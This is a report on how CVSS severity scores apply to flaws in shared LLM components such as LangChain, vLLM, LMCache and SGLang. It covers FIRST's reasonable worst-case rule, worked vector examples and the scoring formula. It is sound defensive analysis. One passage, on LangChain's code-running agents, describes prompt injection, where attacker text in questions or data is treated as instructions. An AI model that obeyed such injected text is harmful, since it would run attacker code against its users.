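# Reasonable worst-case assumptions when scoring flaws in base models and LLM frameworks

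## What a severity score for a library or model stands for

A severity score rates how bad a security flaw is from 0 to 10, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scale. Someone scoring a flaw in a finished product, such as a router, knows what the product does, where people put it and who can send it traffic. But a library is code that other programs embed, so one flaw in it can be present in thousands of applications, some open to the whole internet and some running on a single laptop. Even so, the public record of that flaw usually gives only one score.

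Applications built on large language models (LLMs) depend on shared components such as LangChain, a library for building them; vLLM, a server that runs models and returns their answers; and Starlette, a web toolkit that other frameworks are built on. Many applications also share a base model, a trained model they use through its weights or a hosted interface. The same base model may answer trivia questions in one product and send email in another. To score a flaw in a component or a base model, a scorer has to assume a particular deployment. The score then describes the flaw's severity in that deployment, and readers who don't know what the scorer assumed can't tell whether it fits their own case.

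### Records, scorers and metrics

Each publicly disclosed flaw normally gets a CVE record, a public entry with an identifier such as CVE-2014-0160. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) issue these records. A CNA is often the maintainer of the flawed software and is usually the first to score the flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), republishes the records and scores some of them itself.

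CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports computer security incident response teams. Anyone may use it free of charge, but whoever publishes a score must also publish the vector, the string of metric values used to calculate it. The system dates from 2004. SecurityWeek dates version 3 to June 2015. Version 3.1 followed in June 2019 and version 4.0 in November 2023. This section starts with version 3.1 because it introduced FIRST's rule for libraries.

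Version 3.1 has three groups of metrics. The base group covers what FIRST treats as constant over time and across installations. The temporal group covers things that change, such as whether working attack code exists. The environmental group covers one operator's own installation. Maintainers typically publish only the base score, which comes from eight metrics:

| Metric | What the scorer decides | Values, mildest first |
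|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How remote from the flawed component an attacker can be | Physical, local, adjacent, network |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | High, low |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker must hold before the attack | High, low, none |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody other than the attacker has to take part | Required, none |
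| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches components under a different security authority, such as the operating system outside a sandbox | Unchanged, changed |
| Confidentiality (C) | How much protected information leaks | None, low, high |
| Integrity (I) | How far the attacker can alter data | None, low, high |
| Availability (A) | How far the attacker can stop the service | None, low, high |

One example in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide* is a flaw that lets an attacker on the network obtain a web server's administrator password by sending a simple crafted request. Its vector begins with AV:N/AC:L/PR:N, which means a network attack of low complexity that needs no privileges. The remaining five pairs record no user interaction, unchanged scope, a high impact on confidentiality, and no impact on integrity or availability. The score is 7.5. The attacker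 might well use the password later to do more damage, but the scorer does not know whether the server has anywhere to log in, so only confidentiality counts. Scorers are to stop at a final outcome they are confident an attacker can reach. That limit also matters for libraries, where scorers can easily keep imagining further damage.

A formula, explained in a later section, turns the vector into the number. NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics* lists the version 3.x bands as low (0.1 to 3.9), medium (4.0 to 6.9), high (7.0 to 8.9) and critical (9.0 and above).

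### What version 4.0 changed

Version 3.1 gave quite different obstacles the same "high" attack complexity rating, which lowered the score equally for each. Defeating a memory protection takes engineering work, but an attacker may win a race condition (an attack that works only if two events happen in the right order) just by trying repeatedly. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) split the metric. Attack complexity now covers only defences that the attacker must get around. A new metric, attack requirements (AT), covers conditions that arise from how the system runs, such as a race condition or the need for the attacker to be on the network path between two machines. User interaction also gained a middle value, so that viewing a malicious page counts as less interaction than clicking through a warning.

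CVSS version 4.0 removed the Scope metric. Under version 3.1, a scorer who found that damage crossed a security boundary marked scope as changed and then recorded impacts for whichever component suffered most. Under version 4.0, the scorer records two sets of impacts, one for the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) and one for any subsequent systems that the damage reaches (SC, SI, SA). To separate the two, FIRST has the scorer identify the "system of interest", a set of computing logic with a coherent function and its own security policies. For example, a database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of the smart speaker.

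For a library, the vulnerable system is hard to separate from subsequent systems. A general-purpose library can be used in many applications, and few operators would think of it as a system in its own right, though FIRST's version 4.0 guidance on libraries calls the library the vulnerable system. A scorer has to decide in which category to count harm to the surrounding application, and FIRST's library example does not settle this.

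Version 4.0 also renamed the temporal group "threat" and reduced it to one metric, exploit maturity. It added a supplemental group, which provides extra information but does not affect the score.

### FIRST's rule for libraries

In its version 3.1 specification, FIRST ties the base score to a flaw's intrinsic characteristics and adds that the score "assumes the reasonable worst case impact across different deployed environments". These two criteria mostly give the same values for a web server, but often give different ones for a library. For example, the attack vector is hardly an intrinsic property of a function that parses bytes, since it depends on where the calling program got the bytes. A library's base score therefore depends heavily on the worst-case assumption, and is closer to a convention about deployments than to a measurement of the code.

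Section 3.7 of the version 3.1 user guide sets out the convention. An analyst who scores a library apart from any program that uses it often cannot take those uses into account, and so has to assume one. FIRST tells analysts to "score for the reasonable worst-case implementation scenario" and, when possible, to state their assumptions alongside the score. The glossary defines "reasonable" as, roughly, what most informed people would consider ordinary or usual in the circumstances, and the next section of this report turns that definition into a test. The definition rules out the most damaging deployment imaginable. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, from January 2026, states that the reasonable worst case need not be the absolute worst case, and describes it as a plausible, high-impact scenario in line with how people typically deploy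 the affected assets.

FIRST separately instructs scorers to assume that a library runs with high privileges if it might. The same library can run in programs with different privileges, and a successful attack does more harm when those privileges are high, so this assumption raises the impact metrics. It is unrelated to the privileges required metric, which measures what the attacker needs beforehand. The threshold for the assumption also seems lower than in the rest of the rule. FIRST justifies the network assumption in its example by what programs "would reasonably" do, but for privileges it says only "might". A sensible scorer will probably apply the reasonableness test to both, though the text does not require it.

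Makers of products that use the library should produce scores specific to how they use it, and anyone who scores a flaw in a given implementation must recalculate the score for that implementation. This "must" applies only to someone who has already decided to score the product. The requirement to state the assumption behind the library's score is weaker. It is a "should" qualified by "when possible", even though only that statement would let readers judge whether the score applies to them.

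FIRST (2019) listed the library rule among the new guidance in version 3.1. Section 3.9 of FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* repeats it almost word for word. The scorer now "accounts for" the reasonable worst-case scenario and re-assesses metric values where the older text had a recalculated score, but nothing of substance moved. (The version 4.0 guide lists the guidance as new all over again.)

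Version 2.0 was milder in at least one respect. Scorers of applications that can run with various privileges, such as web servers, were supposed to assume the most commonly used privileges, whereas scorers of libraries under the 2019 rule assume high privileges.

Version 2.0 also produced the best-known example of a shared library score that few people believed. It gave 5.0 to Heartbleed (CVE-2014-0160), a flaw in the OpenSSL encryption library that let attackers read memory from a large share of the web's servers. NIST (2014) conceded that the score did not accurately reflect the flaw's severity. It blamed the way version 2.0 measured impact against the whole host, which meant that losing one application counted as "partial" even if running that application was the machine's main purpose. In FIRST's worked examples for version 3.0, Heartbleed rose to 7.5. Moore, writing for IBM's security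 site, found that two-thirds of the 21 examples had risen. Heartbleed shows how much a single published score for a widely embedded component can depend on a scoring convention. It is little evidence of whether the library rule works, because that rule came some years later and the score rose because the impact metrics changed.

### The image-conversion example

FIRST illustrates the rule with a library that converts images. Programs that accept images from untrusted sources over a network would reasonably use such a library, and in the reasonable worst case they pass images to it without checking that they are valid. Someone scoring a flaw in how the library handles incoming data therefore sets the attack vector to network and explains that assumption in the vulnerability summary.

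If a product maker embeds the same library in a program that opens only local files, the maker rescores the flaw with a local attack vector. Another maker's program may contain the library but never call the faulty function, or may not support the mode that triggers the flaw. An attacker cannot reach the flaw through that program, so the flaw scores 0 there.

FIRST gives no scores for the network and local cases, but its consumer guide has a comparable example. A version 4.0 vector with a network attack vector, no obstacles for the attacker and high impact on all three properties of the vulnerable system scores 9.3. Changing only the attack vector to local lowers the score to 8.6. If the image flaw were that serious, its rating in the program for local files would drop from critical to high, and it would still deserve a prompt fix. The score would fall further if somebody also had to open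 the malicious file. The biggest difference in the example is between 8.6 and 0, and it depends on whether the product can reach the faulty code at all.

The network value may seem to conflict with FIRST's advice elsewhere in the guide to rate a document-parsing flaw as local, however the document arrived. FIRST gives the example of a browser that saves a malicious office file to disk and then starts a separate, vulnerable office program. But a flaw in the browser itself, or in a plugin, that triggers when the data arrives is a network flaw. The rating depends on whether the flawed code is part of the component that receives the data. A library linked into a program that accepts uploads runs inside that program, so its flaws should be scored like the plugin's. FIRST does not make this connection explicitly, but this reading reconciles the two passages. Scorers of LLM frameworks will need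 it because those frameworks often process text and files that another component fetched.

### Three scores for one flaw

The flaw in the image example ends up with several legitimate scores, and people get confused when they compare them without saying which is which. Three kinds of score matter here.

| Score | Who sets it | What it rests on | In the image example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library base score | The library's maintainer, another CNA or the NVD | The code, plus an assumed deployment | Attack vector network |
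| Product score | The maker of a product that embeds the library | How that product calls the library | Attack vector local, or a score of 0 |
| Environmental score | The operator of one installation | That installation's network, controls and importance | Attack vector adjacent, if a firewall keeps the internet out |

A product score is formally also a base score. It uses the same metrics and has to hold for every customer of the product, so the maker still assumes a reasonable worst case, but over a much narrower range of deployments. The library's score and the product's score are therefore easy to confuse. Version 4.0 introduced labels for the groups of metrics used in a score: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat metrics added, CVSS-BE with environmental metrics added, and CVSS-BTE with both. These labels distinguish an environmental score from the other two, but a library's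 base score and a product score are both CVSS-B, so a reader has to check which software the record or advisory names as affected.

Operators calculate the environmental score by replacing base values with ones that reflect their own systems. In an example from FIRST, a MySQL flaw scores 6.4 under version 3.1. An operator whose server is on a secure network unreachable from the internet changes the attack vector to adjacent, which lowers the score to 5.4. Adjustments can also raise the score. If a component requires high privileges for some function by default, but a particular installation grants administrative rights without authentication, FIRST says the operator should set the privileges required to none.

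FIRST allows several base scores for one flaw if each comes with its full vector and names the product versions, platforms or operating systems it covers. If several scores apply and the publisher gives only one, it must be the highest. The rule does not mention different ways of using the same version of a library, which is the variation that matters for a framework. A maintainer would have to interpret the rule loosely to publish one score for applications that pass untrusted input and another for those that don't, and in practice the record ends up with a single, pessimistic score.

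The same division of labour could apply to a base model: the developer would score the model, the maker of a downstream application (a product or service that calls the model) would score the application, and the operator would adjust for the installation. The relevant section of FIRST's guidance, "Software Libraries (and Similar)", does not mention models or explain what counts as similar, so whether it covers a model's weaknesses needs a separate argument.

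### Severity and risk

Critics had complained that organisations were using CVSS base scores where they needed a full assessment of risk. FIRST responded in version 3.1 by stating that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it alone to assess risk. Severity here means how bad the flaw is if someone exploits it under the assumed conditions. Risk also depends on how likely anyone is to exploit the flaw and on what the particular organisation stands to lose.

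The warning is easy to ignore because a single number is convenient as a threshold. FIRST's example of CVSS adoption is the payment card industry's security standard, which requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a vulnerability scoring 4.0 or more. A scanner that looks up only the library's base score would fail a merchant for a flaw at or above that threshold, even if the merchant's software never called the faulty function.

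The score also does not rise with the number of applications affected. FIRST places the number of customers, the money lost in a breach and the lives or property threatened outside the scope of CVSS. A flaw gets the same base score whether ten programs use the library or ten thousand do, so people misread that score when they treat it as a measure of the damage the flaw could do across the software supply chain.

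Version 4.0 adds more pessimistic defaults. Unless the operator enters other values, it scores a flaw as if attackers were already exploiting it and as if the affected system's confidentiality, integrity and availability were highly important to its owner. Yet FIRST says that only three to five percent of CVEs have known exploits, and concludes that consumers should not run a vulnerability programme on base scores alone. In FIRST's view, the result comes "much closer to 'Risk'" once an organisation systematically adds threat and environmental data.

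The severity score for a library flaw assumes that untrusted data reaches the faulty function, and this assumption is harder to remove than the others. An operator can look up whether exploits exist and knows how important its own systems are. But it often cannot see whether a product it bought ever passes untrusted data to that function, so it depends on the product's maker to rescore the flaw.

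## Deciding which deployment is the reasonable worst case

FIRST tells scorers what kind of deployment to assume for a library but gives them no method for finding it. Its definitions and rules supply most of one:

1. List the ways people ordinarily deploy the component. The maintainer's defaults, installation guides, example configurations and container images are all good evidence.
2. Discard the deployments that fail FIRST's tests for what is reasonable.
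3. From the rest, choose the deployment in which an attacker can do the most damage with the least difficulty.
4. Within that deployment, count only the harm that the scorer is confident an attacker can cause.

The scorer should start from the list, because someone who starts from the worst outcome can nearly always find a deployment that permits it. Almost every program has some user who runs it as root on an open network. The scorer should also pick one whole deployment, and not combine the network exposure of one with the privileges of another if nobody would plausibly run the two together. FIRST does not state this rule, and its instruction to assume high privileges whenever a library might have them works against it.

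### The tests for "reasonable"

Under the glossary definition in FIRST's version 3.1 guide, a practice is reasonable if most informed people would consider it ordinary, usual, just, rational or appropriate. "Most" refers to the people judging, not the share of installations. Running one model across several machines may be less common than running it on one, but it counts as reasonable because engineers who serve models for a living would not find it strange. Any one of the five qualities is enough, so a usual practice counts as reasonable even if nobody would call it appropriate, which makes the definition awkward to apply when developers routinely ignore a warning.

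FIRST has a narrower rule for flaws that need a particular setting. Under version 3.0, scorers could count the need for certain settings as part of attack complexity, which lowered the score. Under version 3.1, if an attack works only in a specific configuration, the scorer assumes that configuration, provided it is reasonable. FIRST calls a configuration unreasonable if it deliberately leaves the target vulnerable, for instance by disabling security features, or if it conflicts with documented guidance, such as a non-default configuration that the vendor explicitly says nobody should ever use.

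A flaw therefore does not score lower just because it is in an option that is off by default. For example, a flaw that gives an anonymous attacker on the network full control of a program scores 9.8 under the version 3.1 formula if attack complexity is low, and 8.1 if it is high. If the flaw was in an optional feature, a scorer could once have argued for 8.1, but now has to publish 9.8.

Scorers cannot lower a score by assuming that defenders are careful. They have to assume that the attacker already knows the target's general configuration and default defences. FIRST adds in the version 4.0 specification that protections specific to one site, such as custom firewall filters, belong in the environmental score.

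The last step of the procedure comes from FIRST's rule that analysts should count only the impact they are confident an attacker can achieve. The web server that leaks its administrator's password scores 7.5. In a companion example, a local user with low privileges gets the administrator's password from an operating system. That user can already log in, so the scorer can be confident that they could log out and return as the administrator. All three impacts are therefore high, and the score is 7.8. The scores differ because the scorer knows more about what the second attacker can do with the password.

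After choosing a deployment for a library, the scorer may assume ordinary facts about it, such as that it accepts input from a network, but should not assume further weaknesses around it. Reports on AI frameworks often go well beyond this. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025), an attacker who takes over one node of an AI cluster could run code across the cluster, steal models or install cryptocurrency miners. These outcomes are possible, but a scorer who knows only that the flaw lets an attacker run code in the server process can count only full control of that process and anything else the flaw itself provides.

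### When the details are missing

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has used a much harsher rule. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds details, NVD analysts assume the worst about whatever they don't know. The rule doesn't require that worst case to be reasonable, and a flaw with no details at all gets 10.0. Under CVSS version 3.1, that score requires the damage to cross a security boundary, so the analyst is assuming a consequence that nobody has described.

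This approach has some merit when a vendor stays silent, because customers can't check the details themselves and the vendor can lower the score by publishing more. With an open-source framework, the code is public and the fix usually is too, so the scorer knows how the flaw works. The scorer lacks information about the applications that use the framework, which no single vendor could supply. If scorers extended the NVD's approach to unknown deployments, they would score nearly every flaw in a widely used library as having a network attacker, no required privileges and maximum impact, and the scores would be too similar to tell the flaws apart. FIRST's library rule is meant for unknown deployments, so scorers should use it instead of the missing-details rule.

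### Optional modes: LMCache and Mooncake

LMCache is open-source software that speeds up model servers such as vLLM by storing earlier computation for reuse. In its multiprocess mode, the cache runs as a separate server, and the model's worker processes contact it over ZeroMQ, a messaging library. The server required no login and decoded one type of message with pickle, a Python format that can run code during decoding. A single message could run an attacker's commands, as The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) explains. The security company JFrog disclosed the flaw (CVE-2026-105192) on 7 October 2026 and scored it 9.8.

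JFrog gave the 9.8 specifically to a server with an address that other machines can reach. For an ordinary single-machine installation to match that, LMCache has to run in multiprocess mode, because a copy inside a single vLLM process never opens the port. The operator also has to give the server a reachable address, because by default it accepts connections only from its own machine.

This deployment passes FIRST's tests fairly easily. Installations that span several machines use a reachable address to share a cache, so people who run such systems would find it ordinary. Choosing that address doesn't disable a security feature, since the socket had no authentication. It is also consistent with the project's guidance, because LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines, started the server listening on every network interface. A scorer can also be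 confident about the impact, because the attacker's code runs with the privileges of the LMCache process, and JFrog found that the official container images run that process as root. The vector in OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026) accordingly has a network attacker, no obstacles to the attack, and high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, with scope unchanged.

A scorer who scored the local default instead would assume that the attacker has an account on the machine. The vector would then match FIRST's operating-system example, which scores 7.8. That score would suit many people who run the mode on a single machine, but it would badly understate the flaw for operators who followed the project's own example, so 9.8 looks right.

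Under the configuration rule, the maintainer gets no credit for a safe default, which is a drawback here. In the same multiprocess mode, LMCache's management server listened on every interface by default and also required no login. vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a list of flaws in the software, scores that problem 8.8 under CVSS 4.0. Both flaws have a network attack vector, although this one was exposed by default and the operator had to choose to expose the other.

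Assuming that an optional mode is enabled does not always lead to a critical score. A vLLM flaw (CVE-2026-105756) affects only deployments that use LMCache's multiprocess connector, and The Hacker News reports a rating of 6.5. An attacker can use the flaw to crash the engine but not to run code.

vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving cached data between the machines that serve a model, produced a less consistent set of scores. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source packages, republishes the advisories. In OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025), the flaw CVE-2025-32444 scores 10.0, and the description opens with a note that vLLM installations without the integration are not vulnerable. Six weeks earlier, OSV's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* (2025) had given 9.0 to another flaw in the same integration,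 which also came from unsafe decoding of network messages. Both vectors assume that Mooncake is in use. They differ on where the attacker is and what access the attacker already has.

| Flaw | Setting it depends on | Attacker assumed in the vector | Version 3.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache, October 2026 | Multiprocess mode with a reachable address | Anywhere on the network, no privileges | 9.8 |
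| vLLM with Mooncake, March 2025 | Mooncake integration | On an adjacent network, low privileges | 9.0 |
| vLLM with Mooncake, April 2025 | Mooncake integration | Anywhere on the network, no privileges | 10.0 |
| vLLM across several hosts | Older V0 engine, off by default | On an adjacent network, low privileges | 8.0 |

The March vector fits a cluster on its own private network, and the April vector fits one that outsiders can reach. Each may be correct for its own flaw, since two flaws in one integration can be reached through different sockets. But writing only "assumes Mooncake is enabled" is not enough, because the score changes with the assumption about the network.

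The NVD also scored the April flaw, giving it 9.8 because it left scope unchanged (republished in GCVE, 2025). Although the NVD is known for worst-case scoring, its score was the lower of the two this time. It had no reason to apply its missing-details rule, since the maintainers had described the flaw. The disagreement is over whether the scorer is confident that the damage reaches something under a different security authority, such as another host with its own access controls. If the scorer knows only that code runs inside vLLM, the confidence limit favours 9.8.

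Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how common any of these settings is. The closest evidence is a remark by vLLM's maintainers about the flaw in the table's last row, which requires vLLM to split each model's computation across several hosts. In OSV's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2026), they write that they "do not expect" this to be a common deployment pattern. Their view deserves some weight because they know their users, but it is still an estimate. It also did not affect the score, since every metric in the vector would be the same if half of all vLLM users ran the software that way.

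Measuring how operators deploy LMCache would be hard. An internet scan could count the servers reachable from the internet, but it would miss every server on an internal cluster network, where an attacker who had already broken into one machine could use the flaw. A survey of public configuration files would mostly find copies of the official examples. For now, the project's own examples are the best available evidence of ordinary use, though they show what maintainers suggest, which may differ from what operators run.

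### Attack requirements as a record of preconditions

A version 3.1 vector cannot record that a flaw needs an optional setting, so LMCache's vector is identical to one for a flaw that every default installation has. Version 4.0's attack requirements metric can record some of this. The scorer sets it to "present" if the attack depends on specific deployment and execution conditions, and to "none" if the attacker can expect to succeed against "all or most instances of the vulnerability".

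In the same specification, FIRST repeats the configuration rule and applies it to every base metric, so if an attack needs a specific configuration, the scorer assumes it. (The passage omits version 3.1's description of unreasonable configurations, so the scorer must rely on the general requirement that the worst case be reasonable.) Read strictly, this means that the scorer assumes the optional mode is on, even though it sounds like a deployment condition, and then considers what else the attack needs. The LMCache attack needs only one message to a reachable server, so attack requirements would be "none".

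If the attacker also had to win a race between two events, or sit on the network path between two cache servers, the value would be "present", since turning on the mode would not remove that obstacle. Those are FIRST's two examples of the metric, and neither is a setting that an operator chooses, so the strict reading is probably the intended one. An installation without the mode arguably isn't an instance of the vulnerability, although a scorer who disagrees can argue that a mode few people use doesn't satisfy the phrase "all or most instances".

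At least one published score is consistent with the strict reading. LMDeploy, another language model server, had a pickle flaw in the component that carries messages between machines in "disaggregated serving", where operators divide the work of answering a request among several servers. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* lists a version 4.0 score of 9.3 with attack requirements set to "none". Changing that value to "present" would lower the score to 9.2. The metric barely changes scores this high, so it is useful for the information it gives people who read the vector. Where the precondition is only a setting, the scorer should state it in the description, as vLLM's maintainers did for Mooncake.

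### When the documentation warns against the use

Under version 3.1, a scorer should not have to assume a configuration that the vendor clearly and explicitly prohibits, even if most developers use it anyway. FIRST's configuration rule seems to exclude such configurations through its exception for documented guidance. This conflicts with the glossary, which accepts usual practice as reasonable even when the vendor forbids it. The configuration rule should take precedence because it is more specific and makes no allowance for popular misuse.

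Warnings in AI frameworks are seldom that clear. According to the OSV entry, vLLM's maintainers told operators in their documentation to limit traffic on PyNcclPipe, an optional channel between vLLM machines, to a secured network. A scorer could therefore have treated exposure to outsiders as a breach of the guidance and assumed an attacker on the private network. But PyTorch, the machine-learning library vLLM runs on, opened the socket on every network interface, whatever address the operator supplied, so an operator who entered a private address could still have been exposed to outsiders.

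PyTorch's developers, who received a private report, said the behaviour was intentional. But vLLM's developers treated the result as a vulnerability in their own software and made the socket bind to the address the operator had chosen. The flaw's published score is 9.8. The warning does not justify a lower one, because a maintainer cannot call a deployment unreasonable that people reach by following the instructions.

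Researchers tend to look at what a project shows people how to do. SGLang, another model server, accepts connections only from its own machine unless the operator changes the address. Antiproof's *Three RCEs in SGLang* points out that every serving example in the official installation guide uses an all-interfaces address, and that the project's Docker Compose file shares the host's network. Antiproof therefore describes the exposed socket as part of a standard deployment and lists the flaw at 9.8. This reasoning is persuasive because installation examples are also documented configuration guidance, and operators are more likely to copy a command than to read a security page. When a project's examples contradict its own warning, the scorer should assume the exposed version.

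The evidence can change from one release to the next. According to OffSeq, LMCache 0.5.6 replaced pickle with a safer format, moved the example deployments to localhost and stopped running its containers as root. Someone scoring a later flaw in multiprocess mode could no longer cite those examples as evidence of network exposure or root privileges. Sharing a cache across machines still requires a reachable address, so a network or adjacent attacker would remain a fair assumption, but the scorer would need to justify it without the examples.

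Pickle shows how a warning can shift responsibility without changing behaviour. Python's documentation has long warned developers never to use it to decode untrusted data. But The Hacker News reports that the security company Oligo found this mistake in frameworks from Meta, NVIDIA and Microsoft, as well as in vLLM, SGLang and Modular's Max Server, where it had spread partly because developers copied one another's code. The warning made decoding untrusted data the caller's error, and the CVE records name the frameworks rather than Python, with scores between 6.3 and 9.3. In response to flaws in SGLang, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, recommended that maintainers avoid pickle functions altogether.

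A project may clearly prohibit a use and follow that rule in its own examples while most users ignore it. Version 3.1 excludes the prohibited use, so the score would be too low for most of its readers. A scorer could still include the use by citing the word "usual" in the glossary, but would need evidence that the practice is widespread. A few careless installations found online would not be enough. If they were, scorers could disregard every prohibition, and the reasonable worst case would become the absolute worst case.

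LangChain's opt-in flags are a good test case because the warning is part of the code. A developer who loads a saved FAISS index (a file used for searching documents by meaning) has to set a parameter called `allow_dangerous_deserialization`, because LangChain reads part of the index with pickle. Setting this flag doesn't make a deployment unreasonable, since nobody can load the index without it, including a careful developer who loads only files from their own build process. The scorer should assume that the flag is on and treat the warning as ruling out only files from people the developer has no reason to trust. If an application loads such files, the flaw is in the application. If an attacker could get code to run without the flag, or through an input that LangChain had presented as safe, the flaw would be in LangChain despite the warning.

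The flag `allow_dangerous_code` is harder to handle. It enables agents that answer questions about a table of data by having a model write Python and then running it. LangChain advises developers to run such agents in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can reach. Developers can reasonably provide a sandbox, so a scorer can treat an application without one as violating the guidance. Ensuring that the input is trusted is harder. The agent answers questions that people type about data that may come from anywhere, and either the questions or the data could contain prompt injection, meaning text from an attacker that the model treats as instructions. Few useful applications could follow guidance to simply keep untrusted text away from the agent, and a scorer should not treat ordinary use of a feature as unreasonable because of a warning that so few could follow. For a flaw in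 this feature, the reasonable worst case is an agent that takes questions from strangers and runs the resulting code inside a sandbox.

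## Turning the assumed deployment into a score

After choosing a deployment, the scorer sets each base metric for it. The scorer can set some metrics from the library's code, for example by checking whether the attack works every time. Most of the others depend on the application around the library, so the scorer has to base them on the assumed deployment.

### Where the assumption enters

The attack vector depends on where the application gets the data it passes to the library. If strangers can send that data over the internet, the value is Network. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 Specification Document* tells scorers to choose Network even if the attacker has to be on the same company intranet. Adjacent is for attacks that must start on the same local network segment or inside a restricted zone, such as a VPN for administrators. A scorer who assumes the model server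 is on an ordinary office network should usually choose Network.

Libraries seldom have user accounts, so the Privileges Required value depends on whether the application makes people log in before their data reaches the library. FIRST says the value is usually None when the attacker tricks somebody into opening a malicious file.

Whether an attack requires user interaction depends on how the application handles incoming files. If a website processes uploads automatically, the attacker can act alone, while an attack on a desktop program requires a victim to open the file.

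The three impact metrics depend on what the host process (the running program that loaded the library) can access. The library's code has that program's privileges, so an attacker who takes over the code can usually read the process's memory, open any file its account can open and use any keys it holds. FIRST's instruction to assume high privileges applies when scoring these metrics.

Scorers count only what the attacker gains. In FIRST's example, an attacker who could already read some data can now also change it, so scorers rate only the integrity impact. Someone who can already run any program under an account gains nothing by feeding a malicious file to a loader running under the same account.

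Scope depends on whether the damage reaches anything under a different security authority. FIRST defines a security authority as a mechanism that sets and enforces access control. An application, an operating system or a sandbox can be one. A scorer who doesn't know what surrounds a library often can't tell how many authorities are involved, so scope is the hardest of these metrics to set.

### The version 3.1 formula

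The formula replaces each metric value with a weight, calculates one figure for impact and another for exploitability, and adds them:

```
ISS            = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact         = 6.42 × ISS                                      (scope unchanged)
               = 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15   (scope changed)

Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Base score     = 0                                               (if Impact ≤ 0)
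               = Roundup(min(Impact + Exploitability, 10))       (scope unchanged)
               = Roundup(min(1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability), 10))  (scope changed)
```

ISS is the impact sub-score, which combines the three kinds of harm. Roundup raises the result to the next tenth, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 and 4.00 stays at 4.0. The weights are:

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.2 |
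| Attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68 if scope is changed), high 0.27 (0.5 if scope is changed) |
| User interaction | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

The CVSS group set these weights by sorting real vulnerabilities into severity levels, then working with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the parameters until the scores matched. FIRST accepted deviations of up to 0.5 from the intended level. NIST's draft *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation* reports a closer fit, with the formula's scores differing by 0.13 points on average, and by 0.40 at most, from the nearest scoring systems that completely match the experts' recorded opinions. A one-point gap between two vectors is therefore larger than the formula's own error.

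To see how much each assumption is worth, take a flaw that gives an anonymous attacker on the network full control of the host process, and change one assumption at a time:

| Change to the assumed deployment | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8 |
| Damage reaches something under another security authority | 10.0 |
| Attacker must be on an adjacent network | 8.8 |
| Attacker needs an ordinary account | 8.8 |
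| Somebody else has to act | 8.8 |
| Attacker must work through the local machine | 8.4 |
| Host process can do so little that all three impacts are low | 7.3 |
| Attacker needs an administrator's account | 7.2 |

Three different assumptions give 8.8 because each has a weight of 0.62, so a reader who sees only the score can't tell which one the scorer made. The assumption about the host process changes the score by 2.5 points here, while the choice between a local and a network attacker changes it by 1.4. FIRST's instruction to assume high privileges can therefore matter more than that choice.

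No exploitability weight is zero, and even an attack that needs physical access gets 0.2, so a score of 0 can come only from the impact metrics. If a product contains a library but never calls the faulty function, the flaw has no impact there, and the score is 0 whatever the rest of the vector is.

### LangChain's serialization flaw

CVE-2025-68664 is a flaw in how LangChain saves and reloads its objects. `dumps()` and `dumpd()` turn objects into a form that a program can store or send (serialization), and `load()` and `loads()` turn the stored data back into objects. LangChain marks its own objects with a key named `lc`. According to NVD, `dumps()` and `dumpd()` did not escape ordinary data that contained the same key, so an attacker could submit data with an `lc` key and LangChain would later rebuild it as one of its own objects.

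The main danger is that the attacker steals secrets. According to Corgea's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs*, the fix turned off an option that let the loader read secrets from environment variables, the settings a process receives when it starts. Applications often keep passwords and access keys there. LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5.

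OSV's *PYSEC-2026-373* lists the kinds of application that are exposed. They include applications that:

- stream events through version 1 of `astream_events()`, though version 2 is safe
- stream logs through `astream_log()`
- save untrusted data with `dumps()` or `dumpd()` and then reload it
- pass untrusted data directly to `load()` or `loads()`
- keep chat histories with `RunnableWithMessageHistory`
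- load untrusted documents with `InMemoryVectorStore.load()`

Some developers on this list never call the faulty functions themselves, because LangChain calls them internally to stream results or store conversations. An application that reloads only data it saved can also be exposed, since that data may include a user's message or a model's answer. Chat histories and streaming are ordinary features of chat applications, so a deployment that uses them is a reasonable worst case.

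GitHub issued the CVE record as the CNA in December 2025. GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) reproduces GitHub's vector, which scores 9.3. The vector is for a low-complexity network attack that needs no privileges or user interaction. Scope is changed, and the impact is high for confidentiality, low for integrity and none for availability. On 13 January 2026 the NVD added its own vector, which differs only in setting scope to unchanged, lowering the score to 8.2.

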